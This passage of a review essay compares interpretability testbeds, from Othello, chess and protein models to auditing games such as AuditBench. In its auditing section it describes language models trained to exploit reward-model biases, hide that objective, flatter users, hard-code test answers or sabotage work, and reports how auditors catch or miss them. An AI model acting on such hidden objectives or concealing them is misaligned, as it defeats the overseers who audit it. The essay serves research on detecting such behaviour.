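SAEs trained on networks with random weights scored far lower, so most of the SAEs' success depends on what the networks learned. Karvonen and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that SAEs do not capture all the information in the activations.

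Reconstruction supports this conclusion better than coverage does. An SAE can have low coverage and still contain all the information, like the one with four narrow features. The training loss encourages such features because its sparsity penalty favours having fewer features active. A position with 30 discs needs 30 active features if each describes one square, but fewer if some describe common groups of discs. This may be why the best Othello SAEs could rebuild nearly the whole board although many squares had no good feature. In chess, the reconstruction gap of 0.13 suggests a real loss of information, though some of what is missing could be in features that the precision rule excludes.

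The coverage gap for Othello is also partly an artefact. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the benchmark divides the Othello total by 192 properties, which include "empty" for each square, although only 128 of them can score above zero. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 0.667. The probes' 0.99 is above this limit, so it must have been calculated differently. If the published figure of 0.52 was calculated over all 192 properties, the average over the 128 is 0.52 × 192 / 128 = 0.78, and the gap is 0.21 instead of 0.47.

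An earlier experiment, from 2024, had a much worse result. An SAE with 1,024 features, trained on another Othello network, found only 9 of the 180 board features that linear probes could find. A board feature counted as found if a single SAE feature had an AUROC above 0.9 for it. In the example above, each narrow feature would have an AUROC of about 0.63, because it does not fire in three quarters of the positions where D3 is mine. The broad feature would have about 0.92 if it always fired at the same strength. The SAE with the narrow features would therefore fail this test even though it reconstructs D3 perfectly, while the SAE with the broad feature would pass without ever filling in D3.

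All nine features in that experiment detected whether a square was empty, a property that Karvonen and colleagues' scores leave out. The count rose to 33 after changes to the SAE's design and the layer it read. The figure of 9 out of 180 accurately describes one SAE under one strict criterion, but it is weak evidence of how much of the board SAEs can recover in general.

The benchmark's most useful result may be that SAEs with 8,192 features scored higher on coverage and board reconstruction than those with 4,096, though they looked no better on reconstruction error and sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues also used the benchmark to test a new way of training SAEs. They raised each activation in the usual sparsity penalty to a power *p* and lowered *p* from 1 to 0.2 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of the active features. SAEs trained this way had about the same coverage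 as Gated SAEs, which need 50% more computing to run.

### Who chooses the properties?

Karvonen and colleagues concede that their scores depend on a list of properties chosen by researchers, which may omit concepts the network uses. The rules of the game make it easy to check whether a property is true, but they don't determine which properties belong on the list. For example, one SAE feature in the chess network fires when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces are, and a score based only on which piece is on each square would not count it.

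This problem gets worse in later layers. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained a network on a 6 × 6 version of the game and replaced its MLP layers with sparse dictionaries similar to SAEs. The replacements hardly affected the network's accuracy, so poorly trained dictionaries are unlikely to explain the features that nobody can interpret. For each feature, Zhang then looked for a decision tree over hand-made game properties that predicts when the feature fires. In the first layer, 58.1% of features had a tree with an F1 above 0.99, compared with 1.8% in the last layer. More powerful classifiers seldom helped. Zhang concludes that the list of game properties lacked an adequate one for 13–20% of features.

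The choice of properties also affects which method seems better. Linear probes easily beat SAEs on Karvonen and colleagues' scores, but the probes were trained on the same properties being scored. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compares the two methods on Othello-GPT and prefers SAEs, because they reveal how features combine while probes mainly find whatever helps with classification. This is reasonable if the aim is discovery, but it means giving up the objective score that made the game attractive as a testbed.

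There is also some doubt about whether single directions are the right units. Linear probes need 192 of them, one for each square and content. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced them with a probe that gives each square *s* a list of numbers *r* and each content *c* (empty, mine or theirs) a list *f*, then computes

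score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

where B is a table of numbers calculated from the activations. This probe also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. A generic compression of the linear probes to the same size reached only 85%. The lists for neighbouring squares were also similar, much more so than when Lee and colleagues trained the probe on artificial encodings of the same boards.

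The 192 directions therefore share a structure of squares and contents, which an SAE ignores because it treats each direction separately. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT uses this structure, but if it does, even an SAE with perfect coverage would describe the network incompletely.

### From positions to rules

The rules also determine which moves are legal and how the board changes, so the ground truth can cover more than positions. Cao and colleagues replaced one move in a real game with an illegal one and tested whether the activations reveal the violation. The illegal move was either onto an occupied square, one that trapped no opposing discs, or one that would be legal only for the other player. A linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94.

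They also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures how far the activations travel from one move to the next,

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

and compares each distance with what is normal at that stage of a legal game. It flags a move if the distances become unusually short from that move onwards. The AUROC was 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the features of a Gated SAE, the best of eight designs. This is a modest improvement, and choosing the best of eight on the same games probably exaggerates it. Still, it tests whether SAE features are useful for a task, which coverage cannot do. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the activations they measured cause illegal moves.

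Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, changed the rules of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Many sequences of moves are legal in both this variant and standard Othello but lead to different boards. They trained a single network on 20 million games of each kind without labeling which game was which.

The network used largely the same directions for both boards. Edits with probes from one game worked almost as well in the other. Chawla and colleagues ablated one component at a time to find where the network selects which rules to apply. They traced the selection to a path through the layer 4 MLP, one attention head in layer 5 and the layer 5 MLP. The output of the layer 4 MLP was large on squares where the two games differ and close to zero on the others.

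Chawla and colleagues then steered this circuit on sequences that fit both games. Before steering, the ordinary game's moves received 0.48 of the probability on moves legal in only one of the games. Steering in one direction raised this share to 0.68, and steering in the other lowered it to 0.01. Steering a different head had no effect. The researchers offer the variants as a testbed in which the boards and conflicts are known. They tested only one architecture, and only pairs of games in equal proportions.

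### A known board and a partly known algorithm

Othello-GPT has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it cannot find the current board by replaying the game one move at a time, as a program would. It must combine the moves in some other way, and knowing the rules of Othello is not enough to work out how.

Researchers have partly worked out how the Othello model tracks the board. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy the list of played squares to later positions, which is almost enough to determine which squares are empty. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The model also has a direction in its activations that represents which discs the latest move flipped, and subtracting this direction changes the predicted moves.

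From about the middle of an Othello game, correct moves often appear in an earlier layer of the network than the correct board, so the network does not always compute the board first and then the legal moves. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changes its predictions at this stage, which suggests that two mechanisms operate together.

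Cao and colleagues cite another cautionary result from a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. The model can predict a move after one opening but reject the same move after a different opening that leads to the same board. A probe may therefore read the board state from a network that does not consistently use that information.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed map of the algorithm. Some neurons in the later layers respond to patterns that make a move legal. One fires when F2 is empty, F3 holds an opponent's disc and F4 holds the current player's disc, and it makes the model more likely to predict F2. To find such neurons, Singh and colleagues trained a small decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70%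 of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

They tested the trees by ablating the neurons linked to one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 a legal move. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what the trees describe. But in over 90% of positions with the ablated pattern, the probability did not fall that far, so the network must have other ways to predict the same move.

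Singh and colleagues have published a tool that lists the neurons for a given rule, so that others can check whether their methods find the same ones. The list would provide ground truth about Othello-GPT itself as well as the game, but it is the output of another interpretability method and covers less than half of the neurons in layer 5. If a new method disagrees with the list, either could be wrong, whereas a method that disagrees with a program compiled by Tracr is certainly wrong. The same uncertainty applies to the circuit in MetaOthello, because the researchers wrote the rules but the weights came from training.

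## Language models with a planted objective

The Othello and chess networks are small and trained only on moves. Safety researchers mostly want to find out whether large language models have goals or habits that their developers don't know about. Planting an objective in a large language model lets them test their methods for doing this.

Developers audit models for unwanted behaviour before releasing them, and some audits use interpretability. For example, Anthropic (2026) used natural-language autoencoders, which translate activations into written descriptions, in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. But when an audit finds nothing, either the model has no problem or the auditors missed it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* recommends auditing games to measure how much auditors miss. In these games, one group of researchers trains a model to have a known problem,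 and a second group investigates the model without knowing what the problem is.

### The first auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced this kind of game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). The objective they planted exploits a weakness in how developers train chatbots. People rate a chatbot's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to imitate the ratings, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

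The researchers invented 52 such errors, or biases, and trained a version of Claude to pursue high scores at the expense of what people want. One bias, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs in the dish. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe three stages of training:

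1. The model read synthetic documents that described the biases as real discoveries about reward models.
2. It learned to act on most of the biases, first by imitating example answers and then through reinforcement learning. The researchers left a few biases out of this stage.
3. It learned not to reveal the objective under questioning.

The omitted biases help to verify that a model has the planted objective, because a model that exploits biases it has only read about has learned something more general than a list of habits. The replication, which used Llama 3.3 70B, passed this test.

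Four teams then investigated the original model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send messages to the model, and it failed. This shows that access matters, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, because the successful teams had both. A team might have learned about the biases by reading the training documents, without looking inside the network.

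VentureBeat reports that researchers used SAEs to find features that were connected with the objective and active even on harmless questions. However, those SAEs were trained on the target model's own activations and the planted documents, an advantage that auditors would not have with a ready-made SAE.

In the replication, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tested a ready-made SAE. They added up each feature's activation on the token that marks the assistant's turn and inspected the 20 features with the highest totals. One fired wherever the model exploited a bias, such as when it added an unnecessary decimal point or recommended a film, and also on the planted documents. In ordinary Llama, the same feature fires mainly on chemistry and other technical text. The researchers already knew the biases when they recognised the pattern, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a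 team that didn't know them.

People can play an auditing game only once, because they then know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same game to AI agents with tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability. An agent working alone found the objective in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42%. The interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to finding the objective. These results are better evidence for interpretability than those of the human game, although Anthropic had used the game to develop the agents, which may have inflated their scores.

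### AuditBench

A tool that works on one model with one objective may fail on others, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

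The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways:

- **Transcripts.** The model trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** The model trained on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which researchers observed the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4. It then received the name PRISM-4 and began to act as the documents described.

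Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked. In their summary of the project, Sheshadri and colleagues give confession rates of about 51% for models trained on documents and 9% for those trained on transcripts. Confessions would make the test too easy, so they trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession gives 56 models.

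The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It can always chat with the target and has at most one other tool in each test. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses, and it succeeds if another language model grades any of them as a correct description of the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target, or 896 times for each tool.

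| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are black-box, meaning they use only the target's text. In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, it continues an answer that the auditor has begun. The helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the responses.

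White-box tools, which read or change activations, gave mixed results. AuditBench includes five:

- an SAE
- an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into a guess at the next token
- two kinds of steering, which add a chosen direction to the activations

On the easiest group of targets, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the targets trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The SAE and the logit lens helped little on any group, and steering towards honesty made results worse overall.

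Some successes don't show up in the averages. One behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which the target expresses only when discussing specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose active features included several about AI governance and criticism of government. These features led the agent to ask about AI policy. But the activation oracle succeeded in 14 runs and two of the black-box tools in 15, so the SAE helped but wasn't necessary.

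The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the SAE. The agent always received SAE features for the same 50 general questions, whereas the helper tools let it give a hint and get responses to new prompts. The SAE was also made for ordinary Llama, so its dictionary may lack features for what the model learned later. AuditBench compares only these particular tools, and an improved SAE tool might do much better.

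In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used planted behaviours to train a tool. They trained many models with known behaviours, then trained one set of additional weights that makes any of these models describe its own behaviour. When these weights were added to AuditBench models, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The test seems to have used an earlier release of the models, so the 59% isn't comparable with the 58.0% in the table.

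### Why useful evidence doesn't always help the agent

Running the agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues first tested each tool without it. In one test, a language model received all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, a judge was told the behaviour and decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the agent, which AuditBench calls the tool-to-agent gap.

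One reason is that the agent often doesn't use a good tool. In two thirds of the runs where it had text completion without a helper, it never used text completion. Some behaviours that the helper version reliably revealed turned up in only about 15% of runs with the plain version, although both versions sample from the target in the same way.

A noisy tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Steering towards honesty caused a similar problem, because steered models often confess to faults they don't have.

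An auditor with good evidence may still not think of the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE had a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems. Despite this strong clue, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Judges who know the behaviour can recognise a clue much more easily than an auditor can work out what it means.

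A low score on AuditBench can therefore mean that a tool found nothing or that the agent failed to use what the tool found. The separate tests of the tools help distinguish these cases. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve, which would also change the ranking of tools if white-box tools are harder to use.

### A known behaviour and an unknown mechanism

AuditBench's answer key consists of 14 descriptions of behaviour, which don't specify where or how the network stores each one. The researchers trained each behaviour as an addition to Llama's weights, so they know exactly how the weights changed, but that change is a large set of numbers with no labels for what each one does.

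The game therefore scores how useful a tool is to an auditor, not whether it describes the network correctly. In the AI regulation example, the SAE gets credit if its features lead the agent to the right topic, even if those features do not help produce the scepticism. A method that correctly located the responsible components would score nothing if the agent could not turn the finding into a description. On a program compiled by Tracr, that method would score well and the SAE would not.

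A tool can succeed on these testbeds without examining the model's mechanism. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which researchers train a small random share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has a hidden tendency towards that behaviour picks it up more readily than one that does not. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from an ordinary one, most clearly when the researchers trained 10–20% of the weights. The auditor must already suspect the behaviour, and the method does not show how the network stores it.

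Scoring can be difficult even for behaviour. When Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to the replicated model from the first game, the output described 16 of the 52 biases but never mentioned the objective that connects them, the pursuit of high reward-model scores.

A model may also show its planted behaviour only weakly, so an auditor who finds nothing may be right about the model but still be scored as having failed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 Llama models showed their behaviours more strongly than ordinary Llama. They also released smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. Before testing their method on seven of these, Kane and colleagues filtered the models by how clearly each showed its behaviour compared with ordinary Qwen3-14B, using criteria fixed in advance.

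Training can also add behaviours that researchers did not intend. Because of an error in AuditBench's original training data, some models learned to continue past the end of their answer and write the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, then corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. An agent that correctly reported this behaviour in the original models would have been marked wrong, because the behaviour was not in the answer key.

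Finally, AuditBench cannot measure false alarms, because every target has a hidden behaviour and an auditor who makes nine wrong guesses still succeeds if the tenth is right. A real auditor does not know whether a model has any hidden behaviour. Anthropic came closer to that situation in another blind game, where the auditor had to distinguish three models trained to sabotage the company's work from two harmless ones.

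### Testing explanations of natural behaviour

Planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise in ordinary training. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, published an alternative that plants nothing. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in existing models and tests its causes by editing the prompt:

1. Sample 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
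2. Have a language model flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in various ways, usually 10–15, and sample 30 new responses each time to see whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.
4. Have a judge check whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). It described randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9, but the true range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The names "max" and "min" evidently caused the mistake, since it appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the agent renamed them "a" and "b" without changing what the code does.

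The answer key contains the measured results of such edits, not the agent's explanations, which may be incomplete. Each test item claims that a certain edit changes the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues leave out edits with results in between. This margin is sensible because samples of 30 are noisy. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points, for one measured rate and about 13 points for the difference between two rates. A change of 50 points is nearly four times the latter.

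To score interpretability tools, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some tests, Claude could also consult an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder up to five times. None of the three improved its predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 as the researchers varied how much Claude could use each tool, and no change was statistically significant. They also found no benefit when they tested a second target model or used predictors from OpenAI and Google.

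The tools did influence individual predictions, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, without connecting them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly included the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with auditing games, where the same kinds of tool have helped. They argue that the activations often contain signs of a planted behaviour that are absent from the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, where the predictor can read it. The contrast is weaker for SAEs, which also gave the agent little help on AuditBench.

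The two tests also require different skills. On AuditBench the agent has to discover an unknown behaviour, while on CHIVE it is given a behaviour and a possible cause and has to judge whether they are connected. Karvonen and colleagues argue that for a known behaviour, thinking of the cause is often the easy part. They asked two older Claude models to guess the cause in four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had revealed it, giving them only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the correct cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

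CHIVE's answer key records the model's own behaviour, and anyone can check it by repeating the edit. Like AuditBench's, it does not describe the mechanism. The renaming experiment shows that the names affect Gemma's behaviour, but not which components respond to them. The test also excludes methods that depend on intervention, because ablating or steering the model would come close to running the experiment the predictor is supposed to predict.

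The main weakness is that an auditor who can edit the prompt does not need a tool to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and treat the test as a proxy for harder questions. One example, which no clean edit of the prompt would settle, is whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being evaluated but did not say so in its answer.

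## What a missing match means when the answer key is incomplete

The original AuditBench key omitted a behaviour that some of the models really had, so an auditor could have lost marks for a correct finding. Biological answer keys omit far more. When an SAE feature matches nothing in such a key, there are three possible explanations:

- The SAE invented the feature, for example by blending two true features into one.
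- The network encodes something real that the key does not contain.
- The feature is a step in the network's computation and has no counterpart in the world.

When a known concept has no matching feature, either the SAE missed it or the network never learned it.

### What each testbed can exclude

| Testbed | A feature matches nothing in the key | A concept in the key has no feature |
|---|---|---|
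| Synthetic activations | The SAE invented it | The SAE missed it |
| Compiled program | The method is wrong | The method missed it |
| Othello and chess | Any of the three explanations | The SAE missed it, if a probe finds the concept |
| Planted objective | Any of the three explanations | The auditor missed it, if the model shows the behaviour |
| Proteins and cells | Any of the three explanations | Either explanation, unless a probe finds the concept |

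A missing match is easiest to interpret with synthetic data and compiled programs, because their makers know everything that the activations contain. The answer key for a Tracr model even includes intermediate results, so an unmatched component cannot be an unlisted step in the computation. With a planted objective, the key describes only one behaviour, so an unmatched component may correspond to something else in the network.

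An answer key can lack a concept altogether, or it can include the concept but lack some of its labels. Othello has no missing labels, but the researchers' list of properties may omit the one that a feature detects. Once somebody thinks of that property, a program can label millions of positions for it. The protein database Swiss-Prot has both kinds of gap, and filling either one takes a curator and often an experiment.

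### How missing labels lower the score

Suppose a binding site truly occurs at 100 amino acids in the test proteins, and a feature fires on 90 of them and on 10 others. With a complete key, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. Now suppose the database labels only 40 of the 100, chosen at random:

- The feature fires on about 36 of the 40 labelled amino acids, so recall is still 36 / 40 = 0.90.
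- The other 54 correct firings count as mistakes, so precision is 36 / 100 = 0.36.
- F1 = 2 × 0.36 × 0.90 / (0.36 + 0.90) = 0.51

If the database labels only 30 of the true sites, precision falls to 0.27 and F1 to 0.42, which is below InterPLM's cut-off of 0.5. In general, if the database labels a share *c* of the true sites, this feature's F1 is 1.8c / (1 + c), which falls below the cut-off when *c* is below about 38%. Even a perfect detector would fail if the database labelled fewer than a third of the sites. The evaluation would then count the feature as unmatched and the binding site as a concept without a feature, even though the network had learned the site and the SAE had found it.

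Recall stays at 0.90 only because the labels are missing at random. Real gaps are unlikely to be random, since biologists study some protein families much more than others. Suppose 40 of the 100 sites belong to a well-studied family and the database labels only those. One feature detects the site in every family, and another detects it only in the well-studied one:

| | True F1 | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|
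| Feature for the site in every family | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Feature for the site in one family | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The gap in the answer key reverses the ranking. This could help explain why so many of the labelled features in protein models are family detectors, though the models may also just contain many of them.

### The open-world problem

Researchers who predict protein function faced this problem long before anyone trained an SAE on a protein model. Škunca and Dessimoz (2015), in *Phylogenetic Profiling*, describe the "Open World Assumption", under which "absence of functional annotation is not evidence of absence of function". They cite a 2013 paper in which Dessimoz and colleagues applied the idea to the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), a recurring competition between prediction methods.

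*Benchmarking gene ontology function predictions using negative annotations* (2020) finds that CAFA's definition of a false positive has led it to systematically underestimate precision. The main cause is a shortage of negative annotations, which record that a protein lacks a certain function. To address this, the paper derives negative annotations from the work of experts who trace functions through protein family trees.

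The binding-site example shows why negative annotations help. Suppose the database labels 40% of the true sites and also marks a random 40% of all other positions as confirmed non-sites. Of the feature's 100 firings, about 36 fall on labelled sites and 4 on confirmed non-sites. The other 60 fall on positions of unknown status and don't count towards precision, which is 36 / 40 = 0.90, the true value. Swiss-Prot annotations mark where a site is, and InterPLM treats every other position as a negative.

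An incomplete answer key can distort absolute scores more than comparisons. Škunca and Dessimoz studied how many genomes are needed by a method that predicts a gene's function from the set of species that have the gene. They repeated the analysis after deleting 60% of the annotations at random, and again using only proteins with at least five annotations. Deleting annotations lowered the accuracy, but in both cases adding genomes beyond about 100 helped little. Researchers could test an SAE benchmark similarly by deleting labels and checking whether the ranking of methods changes. To imitate real gaps, they would also need to delete the labels of whole families.

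### How many features match nothing

In InterPLM's best layer, about a quarter of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but Simon and Zou put the share across layers below 20%. Other studies report very different shares:

| Study | Model | Answer key and standard | Share of features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | ESM-2-8M | Swiss-Prot, F1 above 0.5 | Under 20% |
| Setlur and colleagues | ESM-2-8M, layer 4 | InterPro labels for whole proteins, better than chance | 57% |
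| Setlur and colleagues | ESM-2-8M, layer 4 | Geometry, sequence motifs, position or InterPro labels for amino acids, better than chance | 94% |
| Lu and colleagues | RumiFold, trained on function terms | Swiss-Prot, better than an untrained dictionary | 13.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | ESM C | Descriptions by a language model | 100% |
| Kendiukhov | Geneformer, by layer | Five gene databases | 45–59% |
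| Kendiukhov | scGPT, by layer | Five gene databases | 29–34% |

These figures depend on the answer keys and the matching standards as much as on the models. For the same small version of ESM-2, the share of features matched ranges from under 20% to 94%, and most of the geometric matches behind the higher figure are weak. The 100% for ESM C means only that a language model wrote something about every feature. In Lu and colleagues' untrained dictionary, 1.1% of features also received a label, which is a useful reference point. Lu and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds, since a missing Swiss-Prot annotation counts as a negative.

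Some answer keys are too small to label most features. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) trained an SAE with 40,960 features on a larger version of ESM-2. Of these features, 6,421 were coherently active over 5 to 30 neighbouring amino acids, which suggests a functional motif. But their answer key, the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database, contains only about 350 curated motifs, and only 270 of those had enough examples to test. They matched 146 features to 114 of the motifs. Even if all 270 motifs had matched as many features on average as those 114 did, only about 350 features would have had a label.

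### Are the unmatched features real?

Simon and Zou found that many unmatched features respond to consistent patterns. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, examples of proteins that activate a feature and had it describe the feature. Claude used the description to predict how strongly the feature would fire on other proteins. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. The accuracy of a description correlated only weakly (0.11) with how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot. For example, one feature detects a hexapeptide beta helix, a structural motif with no Swiss-Prot annotation.

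This makes it unlikely that most unmatched features are noise, but a feature can match a consistent pattern in proteins without the network having learned that pattern. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights, hundreds of SAE features still corresponded to single amino acids. These features reflect the input, which affects the activations even when the network has learned nothing.

The evidence for single-cell models is weaker. Kendiukhov grouped Geneformer's features into modules that tend to be active together, and 95–98.5% of the unannotated features belonged to a module with annotated ones. But each layer has only 6 to 12 modules, which together contain 96–99.5% of the layer's features, so almost any feature would pass this test. Kendiukhov acknowledges the problem and concludes only that most unannotated features are not random noise. In a stricter test that grouped unannotated features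 by the genes that activate them most, only 2–3% formed clusters of their own, including one for ribosomal proteins.

Ablation gives better evidence because it shows whether a feature affects the rest of the network. Kendiukhov ablated all 4,065 features in a Geneformer layer that were active often enough to test, and found that the average feature had 343 links to features in three later layers. Eight of the 20 most connected features had no annotation, including one with 1,951 links. Kendiukhov presents these eight as evidence that studies of annotated features only are biased. However, 46% of all the features in that layer had no annotation, so one would expect about nine among any 20. The most connected features are no less likely to have a label than the others. The experiment does show that researchers cannot infer from a missing label how much a feature matters to the network.

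A large effect also doesn't prove that a feature is a single concept. In the pentagon network, an SAE could use the direction of feature 2 to represent features 1 and 3, and removing that direction would greatly change the output. The unannotated hubs could be similar blends.

Steering gives a clue to what some unannotated features do. Kendiukhov took 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells and amplified them in immature cells. Amplifying any of the three in Geneformer's last layer moved the model's output towards the profile of a mature cell in every cell tested, though only slightly (about 0.001 to 0.002 in cosine similarity). Two of these three features had no annotation, and their consistent effect makes them good candidates for real biology that the databases lack.

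### Steps with no counterpart in the world

Kendiukhov suspects that other unannotated features are intermediate steps in the computation. In Geneformer, the share of features with an annotation falls from 59% in the first layer to 45% in layer 8, then recovers to 56% in layer 11. The SAEs for layers 8 and 11 reconstruct the activations almost equally well (80.4% and 81.6% of the variance), so a poorer SAE doesn't explain the dip. But in scGPT the share varies only between 29% and 34%, with no clear dip in the middle, so the pattern may be specific to Geneformer.

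Features that persist through the network are also good candidates. In Geneformer, 1.8% of first-layer features reappear in at least four layers, and 3.7% of those have an annotation, compared with about 60% of the short-lived ones. The persistent features might track something about the format of the input, or a laboratory artefact that pathway databases omit.

Biology offers no direct way to confirm why a feature has no match in the answer key. An experiment on cells can show that a feature corresponds to something real, but if the result is negative, the feature might be a computational step, an artifact of the SAE or a biological pattern that the experiment was not designed to detect.

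### Biology's reply: the key can grow

Researchers can't learn anything new about the world from synthetic data, although its answer key is complete. In biology, a feature with no match in the key suggests a hypothesis that researchers can test, and they can then add the result to the key.

The simplest check is to look in another source. Simon and Zou did this for the missing Nudix label and for a feature that detects the peptidase S1 domain. The peptidase feature fired strongly on a protein without the Swiss-Prot label, and they confirmed in InterPro that the domain was there. A third feature suggested where two molecules bind in a group of enzymes, but they say those sites need further validation. None of these cases involved a new laboratory experiment.

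Geometry can fill some gaps in the answer key without a curator, because a program can calculate it from any predicted structure. Setlur and colleagues applied their geometric classifiers to 50,000 families of proteins from environmental samples, which often lack database labels. The classifiers still predicted well where a feature fires (a median area under the precision–recall curve above 0.5) for 376 of the 10,240 features in layer 4, so the approach has worked so far for only about 4% of that layer's features.

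The best example of laboratory confirmation involves predictions from ordinary statistical programs, not features inside a network. In *Directing Experimental Biology*, Hibbs, Myers and colleagues (2009) used three programs to predict which yeast genes help to build and maintain mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. The database listed 106 such genes. The researchers chose the 183 most confident predictions outside that list and tested yeast strains that each lacked one of the genes. The tests confirmed 123 of the predictions, or 67%. Scored against the database, all 183 would have counted as false positives.

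They then added the confirmed genes to the programs' training data and tested another 52 predictions, of which 17 passed. In total, 60% of the predictions passed, compared with 25% of 48 genes chosen at random. The random genes are an essential control because losing a gene can damage mitochondria indirectly. For example, one random gene that passed encodes a histone, a protein that packages DNA, and its loss disrupts the cell's metabolism in general.

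The study more than tripled the number of known genes, adding 235 to the original 106. For 135 of these, the evidence was already in published papers but the database had not recorded it. The other 100 were new discoveries. (The companion paper, *Computationally Driven, Quantitative Experiments Discover Genes Required for Mitochondrial Biogenesis*, reports 109 confirmed proteins, 68 of which had no previously known function.) So when a biological answer key is missing an entry, a literature search may be enough to supply it.

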